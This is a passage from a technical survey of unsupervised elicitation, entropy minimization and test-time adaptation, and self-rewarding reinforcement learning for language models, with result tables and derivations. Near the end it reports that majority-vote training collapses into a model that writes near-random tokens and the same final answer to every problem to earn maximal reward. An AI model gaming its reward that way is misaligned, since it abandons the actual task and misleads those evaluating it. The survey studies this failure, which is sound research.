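A response with a probability of 0.01 contributes 100 to the average and has only about a 40% chance of appearing in 50 samples. Hard prompts dominate the coefficient, C. If the likeliest response has a probability of 0.5 on half of the prompts and 0.001 on the other half, C is 501. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that can only draw and score samples needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this requirement for some kinds of model.

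It is enough for training to raise the probability of the most likely response above one half, because greedy decoding is then sure to find it. But coverage concerns the most likely response even when that response is wrong, so the theorems guarantee that the model will learn to produce it without guaranteeing that it is correct.

The researchers trained Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, on three tasks, using 50 samples per prompt. Accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school mathematics, compared with greedy decoding from the original model. A Mistral model gained 9% on competition mathematics, with a large margin of error. These figures are favourable because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point reached during training. When they picked the most likely of several samples without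 training, drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they attribute this to the model's poor performance, which made its probabilities a weak guide to the correct answer.

### Labels chosen to fit one another

Instead of judging each answer separately, an algorithm can look for a set of labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It labels statements as true or false and gives each complete set of labels the score

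U = α × Σ log P(label i | statement i, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions.

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label after seeing the rest, and α sets its weight. The score is high when "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" are marked true and their opposites false, because one idea of harmlessness explains all four labels. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "true", so the score subtracts the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked as correct.

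Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few statements, typically eight.
2. It picks another statement, which may already have a label, and assigns the label that the model finds likelier given the others.
3. It resolves contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, it may still accept, but less often for larger drops and later in the search.

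The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the finished labels and compared them with models trained on other labels. The table gives accuracy in percent. The reference labels are the benchmark's true labels, except on the last task, where they come from crowdworkers.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school mathematics | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
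| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

Human annotators got only about 60% right on the gender task, so ICM probably did better than training on their labels would have. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human preference labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

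On TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong, because the search could revise them in later steps. Starting with random labels or the model's first guesses for the entire data set was worse, and the search often got stuck.

ICM's labels were no better than random guessing when Wen and colleagues tested the method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The model saw only an instruction to judge which poem was better, so any coherent set of labels the search found would reflect the model's own idea of a good poem. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can bring out a concept only if it is already salient to the model.

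In another test, ICM labels worked better as prompt examples than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. This looks like the reverse of the bird example, where scattered errors did less damage. A likely reason is that the model was inferring the task from its prompt, which random errors make harder than errors that fit the concept it already has. The finding helps explain the good scores, but it also suggests that the model easily picks up consistent mistakes.

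### Follow-ups and stress tests

Much simpler methods come close to ICM on the same tasks. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, reports that just putting examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53 to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many with true labels. Feeding the model's predictions back as examples and removing contradictions closed 83 to 100%. These tasks seem to require little more than reminding the model what the question is, which makes them a weak test of whether a method can correct a model's misreading of the task.

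The follow-up also weakens two parts of the original evidence. On TruthfulQA, the rule for contradictions used the true labels to decide which answers had to agree, so one obvious answer could determine the rest. And when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. A user without true labels would not know to stop at 75%. Shrivastava and colleagues had confirmed their settings with the original researchers, and others told them of similar trouble.

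In separate work, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei had more success on a contested subject, applying ICM to moral judgments with four language models. They report that it outperformed pretrained models and chatbots on moral benchmarks, which measure agreement with their own labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that covers ICM, debate between models and repeated relabelling. It treats coherence as a way to prevent overfitting, and the pretrained model provides the prior expectations. Self-improvement succeeds when those expectations closely approximate the process that produced the data. This condition is a form of confidence-correctness alignment, and one cannot tell whether it holds from the coherence of the labels.

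In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether unsupervised methods judge the quality the prompt asks about when the text also varies in another. One task uses political statements with two unrelated sets of labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Most methods separated the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On comments from news sites, they also tended to find toxicity when the prompt asked about another quality, such as sexual explicitness.

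These failures are a clear case of entrenchment because the methods found a real pattern and strengthened it instead of the requested one. The experiments covered a substitute for ICM that uses less compute and reuses predictions as examples, along with several methods that read the answer from the model's activations. They did not include ICM itself, but its score also rewards any labelling the model can predict consistently.

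Performance also fell when nearly all training examples had the same answer, as would happen in a search for rare malicious code. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, only partly helped. None of the methods was reliable on any of the challenges.

### Slower teachers, fresh networks and confidence thresholds

Some safeguards are meant to keep the labels from following every change in the model. In the mean-teacher method, the labels come from a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. If each update keeps 99.9% of the old average, it takes about 700 updates to replace half of it, so a sudden mistake in the student has little immediate effect on the labels.

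In Arazo and colleagues' comparison, mean teacher had lower error than training on the true labels alone, but the size of the improvement varied. On CIFAR-10 with 500 true labels, it reduced the error from 43.6% to 27.5%. On a harder set with 100 classes and 4,000 true labels, it reduced the error only from 75.7% to 72.5%, while adding mixup to ordinary training on the true labels gave 72.0%. Mean teacher also trains the model to give consistent answers on altered images, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a slow teacher. Arazo and colleagues' final method, which had no separate teacher, reached 8.8% error on CIFAR-10 with 500 true labels.

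An averaged model can also help identify doubtful labels. Wei and colleagues let the classifier ignore the pseudo-labels that the averaged model fitted worst, and minimised entropy on those images instead. Together, these changes improved accuracy on all six transfers between image collections, and raised it from 81.4% to 93.8% on the digits with coloured backgrounds. An error that persists throughout training will also enter the average, so this check works best on labels that conflict with what the model learns from the rest of the data.

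Retraining from scratch should prevent a network from carrying over weights that have already fitted wrong labels. Wei and colleagues trained a fresh classifier but did not compare it with continued training, so their results do not show how much retraining from scratch contributes. The evidence on how often to relabel is better. Chen and colleagues proved that, in their setting, relabelling after every training step is equivalent to minimising the confidence loss directly, with no fixed labels to constrain the model.

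When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples and relabelled them repeatedly, several of their methods collapsed to an accuracy of 50 to 55% within one or two passes. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse. This stops errors from compounding but doesn't correct the original ones. With fixed labels, most methods did no better with 30,000 examples than with about 2,000, while training on true labels gained about ten points.

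Confidence thresholds remove labels in which the model has low confidence. Shrivastava and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 64 most confident "true" and 64 most confident "false" predictions from each batch of 512. On TruthfulQA, the most confident predictions were much more accurate than average, and one round of selection helped. On mathematics and Alpaca, they were only slightly more accurate than average. After further rounds, selecting by confidence was not much better than choosing predictions at random.

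The certainty that Arazo and colleagues measured on images the model got wrong suggests one reason. As training raises the model's confidence in its errors, more of them pass the same threshold. People could label the items that the threshold rejects, but they would not see the confident errors. Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A useful confidence score would be high for the mathematics problems and low for the opinions, but none of the methods separated the two reliably.

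## Entropy minimization on unlabelled test inputs

Entropy minimization changes a model directly so that its predictions become more confident, without the pseudo-labels that self-training usually keeps fixed for a while. Developers often apply it while the model is in use, to the same unlabelled inputs the model has to classify, a practice called test-time adaptation. They do this to handle distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives later. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, report that most methods address shifts in the inputs alone, such as fog or a new camera, where the right label for a given input stays the same.

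### Decision boundaries in sparse regions

Entropy minimization predates test-time adaptation. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, note that unlabelled examples don't help train a classifier unless one assumes some link between the inputs and the labels. They assume the classes are well separated, so the boundary between two classes should pass through a region with few examples. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so if the boundary cuts through a dense group of unlabelled examples, many predictions have high entropy. Lowering the entropy moves the boundary to a sparser region.

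Training maximizes the log-likelihood of the true labels minus λ times the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabelled examples. On artificial problems with two Gaussian classes, adding the entropy term lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. The unlabelled examples helped most when the classes overlapped little.

Grandvalet and Bengio also tested data that broke the assumption. The examples formed two clusters, but the true boundary ran through the middle of each one. Cross-validation on the labelled examples set λ close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained without the unlabelled data. Test-time adaptation has no labelled examples, so it lacks this safeguard against a wrong assumption.

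### Tent

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, made entropy the only objective. (The same objective later became a reward for language models and a target for training steering vectors.) Tent changes only an image classifier's normalization layers, which bring the network's internal signals to a standard mean and spread, then multiply each by a learned scale and add a learned shift. It processes a stream of test images in batches:

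1. It replaces the means and spreads from training with those of the current batch.
2. It classifies the images and computes the average entropy of the predictions, where each image contributes −Σ pₖ log pₖ over the classes k.
3. It takes one gradient step on the scales and shifts to lower that average. The change takes effect from the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Tent updated all the parameters, it never did better than the original model.

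The main test of Tent used ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. Tent's error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for step 1 alone, which recomputes the means and spreads. On a smaller collection with 100 classes, the error was 67.2% without adaptation, 42.6% with step 1 and 37.3% with all of Tent. Most of the improvement there came from step 1, which does not sharpen the model's predictions.

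Tent also failed on some shifts. It reduced the error of a model trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits from 18.2% to 10.0%, but it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when the model was trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers. When the starting model is usually wrong, making it more confident mostly strengthens wrong answers. Tent also gave no improvement on two test sets of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the original process, where the shift was natural and its cause unknown.

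### The entropy gradient

With two classes, let p be the probability of class A and z its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The entropy, measured here with natural logarithms, is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Its derivative with respect to p is −z, and the derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). The chain rule gives

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p).

Lowering the entropy means moving against this gradient, so z changes in proportion to +z p(1 − p). Whatever the true label, this moves z further from zero, up when class A leads (z > 0) and down when class B leads (z < 0).

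The push is zero when both classes have a probability of 50%. It is 0.10 when the leading class has 60%, peaks at 0.22 at about 82%, and falls to 0.05 at 99%. If Tent could adjust each image's log-odds separately, small steps would only make every existing answer more confident.

### How shared parameters can change an answer

Tent cannot adjust images separately because they all pass through the same scales and shifts. Suppose an image's log-odds are γs + n, where s is a signal that the shared scale γ multiplies and n is everything else. The scale starts at 1, and a batch contains three images:

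- a clear image of class A, with s = 2 and n = 0
- a clear image of class B, with s = −2 and n = 0
- an unclear image of class A, with s = 0.5 and n = −0.6.

The unclear image has log-odds of −0.1, so the model wrongly assigns it to class B. On its own, this image would lower γ and make the model more confident in the wrong answer. But each clear image pushes γ up with a force of 0.42, while the unclear one pushes it down with only 0.01, so γ rises. Once γ passes 1.2, the unclear image's log-odds become positive, and further steps make the model more confident in the right answer.

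The same update would turn a right answer into a wrong one if the unclear image belonged to class B. Tent helps when the changes that make predictions on clear images more certain also move predictions on unclear images toward the true classes.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

In this example, the model classifies the clear images correctly from the start, which fits the original argument for Tent that confident predictions are more often correct. In 2024, however, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found in *The Entropy Enigma* that Tent depends on correct predictions much less than this argument suggests. They adapted a model to noisy ImageNet photographs and measured its accuracy on held-out ones. Adapting to all the images raised accuracy by 12.38 percentage points. When they removed from the adaptation set the 45% of images that the model had initially classified correctly, accuracy still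 rose by 10.50 points. When they removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten most likely answers, it rose by 7.88 points.

They explain this in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers the network computes for each image just before classifying it. Entropy minimization gathers the embeddings into tighter clusters. Images of one class can lie near one another even when the model mislabels them, so they can still help form a useful cluster.

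The researchers followed this process for 50,000 steps on three collections of damaged images. Accuracy first rose and then fell, and the turning point varied with the data. The clusters became better defined in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling.

While accuracy was rising, the clusters stayed close to the average embeddings of the matching classes in ordinary photographs, and larger gains in cluster quality went with larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.70). Later the clusters drifted away from those averages, and larger drift went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Low entropy and neat clusters therefore don't show that adaptation is still helping. The drift is more informative, but measuring it requires embeddings of ordinary labelled photographs, which someone adapting a model often doesn't have.

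### Estimating accuracy from changed answers

Press and colleagues used these findings to estimate a model's original accuracy on new images without labels. If the images already form good clusters, entropy minimization should change few answers. Their method, Weighted Flips, has four steps:

1. Record the model's answers to 1,000 images.
2. Adapt the model for 1,000 steps.
3. Add up the answers that changed, giving more weight to those in which the model was initially more confident.
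4. Convert the total x into an estimated accuracy, in percent, with the formula 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

A total of 0 gives an estimate of about 76%, and a total of 100 gives about 47%. The researchers fitted the formula to labelled photographs with other kinds of damage, so the method needs labels once, but not for each new data set.

The method estimates how accurate the model was before adaptation by counting changed answers, without checking whether each change was a correction. Across 23 data sets, its estimates were off by 5.75 percentage points on average, compared with 8.17 for the next-best method. Its largest average error on any data set was 21.6 points, on natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

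### Clusters that merge before adaptation

The drift that Press and colleagues describe develops over many steps. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace some failures to distribution shifts that, before the first step, have already moved images of one class into the region that the model assigns to another. Tent leaves the final classifier unchanged, so it treats the merged group as one cluster and tightens it.

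One sign of this is prediction bias, in which the model assigns too many images to some classes and too few to others. The table shows the share of images in the most affected class. In the first two rows, the model learned to detect tumours in tissue images from hospital 2 and then adapted to images from another hospital.

| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before adaptation | Predicted after adaptation |
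|---|---|---|---|---|
| To hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| To hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet with moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet with heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

At hospital 4, entropy minimization reduced a moderate bias. At hospital 5, the bias was larger, and the adapted model classified every image as normal. In a case like this, the model already classifies more than half of the tumour images as normal, so each update pushes the rest toward the same label. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes many photographs resemble geysers.

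These are clear cases of entrenchment, because the misreading existed before adaptation, which then spread it to images the model had classified correctly. The four examples don't show how much bias is too much, because they leave a wide gap between the mild and severe cases.

### Equal weight for each predicted class

The researchers propose Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR) to counter the bias. DSBR divides each image's entropy by K × P, where K is the number of classes and P is the recent share of predictions that went to the image's predicted class. If a two-class model classifies 85% of images as normal and 15% as tumours, each "normal" image gets a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" image gets 3.33, so the two groups have the same total weight. P is a running average that keeps 90% of its old value at each batch, so it stays usable when batches are small.

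The researchers tested DSBR on four medical collections. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of residual networks, a common type of image classifier.

| Collection | Images | No adaptation | Tent | DSBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDSCamelyon: breast tissue from five hospitals | 455,954 | 87.4% | 87.9% | 96.5% |
| Histopantum: tissue from four types of cancer | 281,142 | 86.6% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
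| MammoBench: mammograms from five collections | 14,529 | 59.4% | 58.8% | 62.7% |
| GliomaMRI: brain scans from three collections | 1,146 | 42.9% | 44.3% | 44.0% |

DSBR gained 4.2 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the best of the four competing methods. With vision transformers, another type of classifier, the gains were 2.6 and 2.3 points. Neither Tent nor DSBR helped much on the brain scans, where the starting models were poor.

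Tent slightly raised average accuracy on WILDSCamelyon, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. DSBR did not collapse on any pair. The researchers tested each model on separate images after adaptation had finished, because a running average over the whole stream can look acceptable even if the model has become useless by the end.

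DSBR improved the models' ranking of images much less than their answers. With residual networks, it raised AUC by an average of only 0.2 points, while Tent lowered it by 1.3. On WILDSCamelyon, the original models already had an AUC of 97.0%, so they usually gave a tumour image a higher tumour score than a normal one. Much of their error came from a badly placed decision threshold, and moving it might have been enough to produce a good part of the improvement in their answers.

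Equal weighting works best when the model predicts its most common class more often than that class occurs. If 99% of patients are healthy and the model predicts "normal" at that rate, DSBR gives each "abnormal" prediction about 99 times the weight of a "normal" one, even if the "abnormal" prediction is wrong. In a test on ImageNet-C with uneven classes, DSBR still raised a vision transformer's balanced accuracy by 14.2 points, compared with 5.9 for Tent. That test had 1,000 classes, so it is limited evidence about a two-class screening programme.

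### Small batches, mixed shifts and imbalanced classes

A test-time method also has to cope with the order in which images arrive. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies three common conditions that can make Tent useless or harmful: small batches, batches that mix several kinds of damage, and batches that contain mostly one class at a time.

All three distort the batch means and spreads that Tent first computes. A single image gives a poor estimate, one average cannot fit both foggy and noisy images, and a run of cat photographs makes features of cats look like features of the whole stream. In the researchers' tests, a network that normalized across the batch did much worse on batches of fewer than eight images.

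Networks that normalize each image separately were more stable, but they could still collapse. Under severe noise, one such network began to predict the same class for every image. Its gradients grew sharply during the collapse and then shrank almost to zero.

Niu and colleagues concluded that images with large gradients were disrupting the model. Their remedy, SAR, first appeared in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) and has three parts:

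- **An entropy filter.** SAR ignores images whose entropy is above a threshold. Filtering by gradient size directly is difficult because typical sizes differ between models and kinds of damage.
- **A sharpness-aware update.** Some images with large gradients pass the filter. SAR therefore finds a small change to the weights that would raise the entropy as much as possible, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights at which small disturbances matter little.
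- **A reset.** If the running average of the entropy falls abnormally low, SAR restores the original parameters.

Nielen and colleagues compared SAR with several other methods at the highest severity of ImageNet-C. DeYO adds a filter based on how much the prediction changes when the shapes in an image are destroyed. ROID averages the adapted weights with the original ones and corrects for class proportions. The table gives accuracy for a residual network that normalizes each image separately. The DSBR version here used a slower running average, which keeps 99% of its old value.

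| Method | Ordinary stream | One class at a time | Mixed damage | One image per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.3% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| SAR | 36.7% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 35.8% |
| DeYO | 44.1% | 44.1% | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% | 37.6% | 0.1% |
| DSBR | 49.7% | 46.8% | 43.0% | 41.6% |

SAR, DeYO and DSBR improved on the original model in every column. ROID failed almost completely in two of them. With a vision transformer, however, it reached 86.4% when the classes arrived one at a time, the best result in that test. DeYO did not help on every kind of image. On Histopantum, it lowered a residual network's balanced accuracy from 86.6% to 76.1%.

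### Why filtering works, and what it misses

Nielen and colleagues dispute the gradient explanation. They measured each image's gradient before adaptation, sorted the images into bands by gradient size and adapted the model to each band separately. Results were about the same in every band, both in settings where adaptation usually worked and in those where it failed. They argue that large gradients are an effect of collapse. However, they tested only the initial gradients, which does not rule out that an image becomes disruptive later.

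They offer another reason why the entropy filter helps. When clusters merge, many of the images that have crossed into the wrong class lie near the boundary, where entropy is high. Removing them leaves a gap that helps the clusters separate again.

But like the confidence thresholds in self-training, the filter lets confident errors through. Suppose it rejects two-class predictions with entropy above 0.4 bits. A wrong answer at 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits and passes, while a right answer at 60% has an entropy of 0.97 bits and is rejected. A lower threshold would reject more uncertain answers and still keep the confident error. Filtering by gradient size would not catch it either, because the gradient at 99% is small. Many such images can still have a large combined effect if they move the shared parameters in the same direction.

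### Resets and anchors

Resets limit how long errors can build up. SAR resets the model when its entropy becomes abnormally low, because this is a sign of collapse even though low entropy is the training objective. The reset was triggered only three times in all of Niu and colleagues' experiments with SAR. RDumb is a simpler method that restores the original model every 1,000 steps.

A reset undoes the changes but not the bias that caused them. In the fog example, the restored model would again classify a quarter of the images as geysers. A reset after 1,000 steps would also have come too late on that stream, because Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches.

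An anchor instead limits how far the model can move. EATA combines an entropy filter with a penalty for moving the weights from their original values. Press and colleagues report that, in earlier tests on long streams, EATA was the only adaptation method whose accuracy did not eventually decline. An anchor preserves what the original model got right, but it also keeps the model close to its original errors.

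Niu and colleagues later added a check on the embeddings. They average the embeddings of all the classes and run the classifier on the result. A balanced classifier should give every class about the same probability, so a much higher probability for one class indicates bias. During a collapse, this bias began to grow early in adaptation. Their extended method, SAR², penalizes it, along with embeddings whose dimensions duplicate one another. They report that SAR² never triggered the reset and had 21.9% higher accuracy than SAR in a long test with imbalanced classes.

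### Emotions in speech

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classification. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) tested 11 adaptation methods on recordings from the IEMOCAP and RAVDESS collections. Six of the methods, including Tent, SAR and EATA, were based mainly on entropy minimization. The table compares their average accuracy with that of the best method that adapted without gradient updates.

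| Task | No adaptation | Six entropy methods, average | Best without gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speakers, IEMOCAP | 67.1% | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| New speakers, RAVDESS | 72.5% | 72.1% | 73.8% |
| From acted to more natural speech | 51.3% | 49.7% | 51.5% |
| Between collections, RAVDESS | 37.8% | 34.4% | 43.8% |
| Between collections, IEMOCAP | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.2% |

Tent and SAR changed accuracy by no more than half a point on any task. Among the six entropy methods, the largest loss came from DSUTA, a method designed for speech recognition, which lowered accuracy on RAVDESS from 37.8% to 30.5% in the test between collections. Its F1 score, which gives equal weight to all four emotions, fell from 26.7% to 14.9%. A model that always gave the same answer and was right 30.5% of the time would have an F1 score of about 12%, so DSUTA was probably close to giving the same answer for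 every recording. LAME lowered accuracy on this task even more, to 28.7%, although it makes no gradient updates and only pushes similar recordings toward the same answer.

Dong and colleagues attribute the poor results to ambiguity. A sentence can sound both sad and angry, but entropy minimization pushes the model toward a single answer. This fits Grandvalet and Bengio's finding that unlabelled examples help less when classes overlap. However, the starting models were also weak on several tasks, and the benchmark does not separate these two possible causes.

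Confidence was still useful in some of the better methods. T3A, the best method for transfer between collections, recalculates the typical features of each emotion from the model's most confident predictions and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. FOA, which did best on new speakers, does minimize entropy but also keeps the average and spread of the features close to those of the training data.

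## Reinforcement learning from a model's own agreement and confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several responses to a problem, a rule gives each response a score called the reward, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. For mathematics, developers usually compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known solution. In 2025, several groups instead based the reward on agreement among the model's responses or on the model's confidence, so training needed only the problems. As with entropy minimization, such a reward can improve accuracy or make the model more confident in its mistakes.

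### Rewards without an answer key

He et al. compared five rewards of this kind. One counts agreement between responses, and the other four use the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing.

| Reward | Score for one response |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common among the samples, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | How far the model's next-token distribution was from uniform, averaged over the response |
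| Token-level entropy | Minus the entropy of the next-token distribution, averaged over the response |
| Trajectory-level entropy | The log-probability of each token written, averaged over the response |
| Sequence probability | The product of the probabilities of all the tokens written |

Agarwal and colleagues used both entropy rewards in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits them with the first study of entropy minimization in the later training of large language models. A method called Intuitor uses self-certainty as its reward.

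### The gains reported in 2025

The best-known majority-vote method is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*. It trains a model on the same unlabelled problems that later test it:

1. The model writes 64 responses to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label.
2. The method keeps 32 of the responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that match the label.
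3. It updates the weights, then repeats the process with new responses from the updated model.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. AIME and AMC are American school mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
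| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The trained models also did better than the votes that had first supplied their labels. With 1,024 samples per problem, a majority vote by the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8%, while single responses from the trained model scored 68.1%. (He and colleagues, who report this comparison, label the test AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those for AMC.)

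*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports similar success for RENT, which rewards low token-level entropy. Accuracy rose across several model families on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC, AIME and GPQA. The largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models, whose accuracy started at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. Such models can gain a lot just by learning to present their answers in the expected form.

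The TTRL results show signs of the same effect. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% right on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle level, so something other than difficulty was lowering its score on the easiest problems. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a cutoff at 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. The model probably learned, in part, to stop and state its answer. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

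Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards. Most reported much lower scores for the original models than standard evaluations do, and in several cases the trained model did worse than the original when correctly evaluated. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that gains with little or no supervision appear mostly in Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The smaller TTRL gains on Llama are therefore useful evidence that the effect isn't confined to one model family.

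### What a full update does to the majority answer

He and colleagues analyse training that maximizes the average reward minus β times a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model. At the optimum, the derivative of this objective must be the same for every response, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. This gives

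reward − β log(new probability / old probability) = constant,

so the new probability is proportional to the old probability times e^(reward/β). Under a majority-vote reward, responses with the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β) and all others by 1. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Dividing this by the remaining probability shows that one full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. If the majority answer starts with a 40% share, one step raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81 and its share to 64%. The next two steps raise the share to 83% and 93%, whether the answer is right or wrong.

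The share keeps growing because each step uses the latest model as its reference. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference and the reward stayed fixed, the best share would remain 64% however long training lasted.

### The convergence theorem and its rate

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that a majority-vote reward drives the favoured answer's probability to 1 even when that answer is wrong. He et al. give a theorem for how fast this happens. If the vote picks the same answer at every step and each update raises that answer's probability, the probability converges geometrically to 1 at a rate of e^(−1/β). Late in training, each step multiplies the remaining gap by this rate, which is about 0.37 for β = 1.

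These assumptions don't justify the rate. They don't even guarantee certainty, since a share could rise from 40% to 45%, then 47.5% and so on, without ever passing 50%. The proof uses a stronger assumption, that every update covers at least a fraction η of the distance a full step would cover. Late in training, the gap then shrinks at each step by a factor of at most

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)).

This equals e^(−1/β) only when η is 1, but real training takes one small gradient step at a time. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the factor for β = 1 would be 0.94, and closing nine tenths of the gap would take about 35 steps instead of two or three. The stronger assumption supports convergence to certainty, but the stated rate holds only for full steps.

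The default experiments also had no KL penalty, so β was effectively zero and a single full step would reach certainty. When the researchers added a penalty, they set β to 0.005, which makes the factor e²⁰⁰. The actual speed must therefore depend on the learning rate and other training settings.

He and colleagues measured this process on four MATH500 problems, training on each separately with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answers' shares rose from 7 to 15% at the start to 18 to 40% at step 10, 80 to 91% at step 20 and about 99% or more at step 50. The majority answer never changed on any of the problems. This confirms the direction of the process, but the majority was stable partly because of the large number of samples, whereas ordinary runs used eight. One of the majority answers started with a 12.7% share. An answer with that share is missing from eight samples about a third of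 the time, and the vote then rewards a different answer.

The theorem also assumes that each problem has its own model. If that were true, a finished run would score the same as the original model's majority vote. TTRL scored higher, and the long runs described next scored far lower.

### Rise and collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 with 32 responses per problem. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with true answers on all three tests. Later, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while test accuracy and the accuracy of the rewards fell.

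The researchers varied the temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the number of responses per update, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples per problem, but stayed stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push toward the majority answer. Using very few responses per update, which meant reusing rewards after the model had changed, caused collapse within 20 steps. The KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Even when the researchers combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

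Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On two training sets, majority-vote rewards matched the peak accuracy of training with true answers. On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three quarters of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Always giving the same answer earns the highest possible reward because every answer matches the majority.

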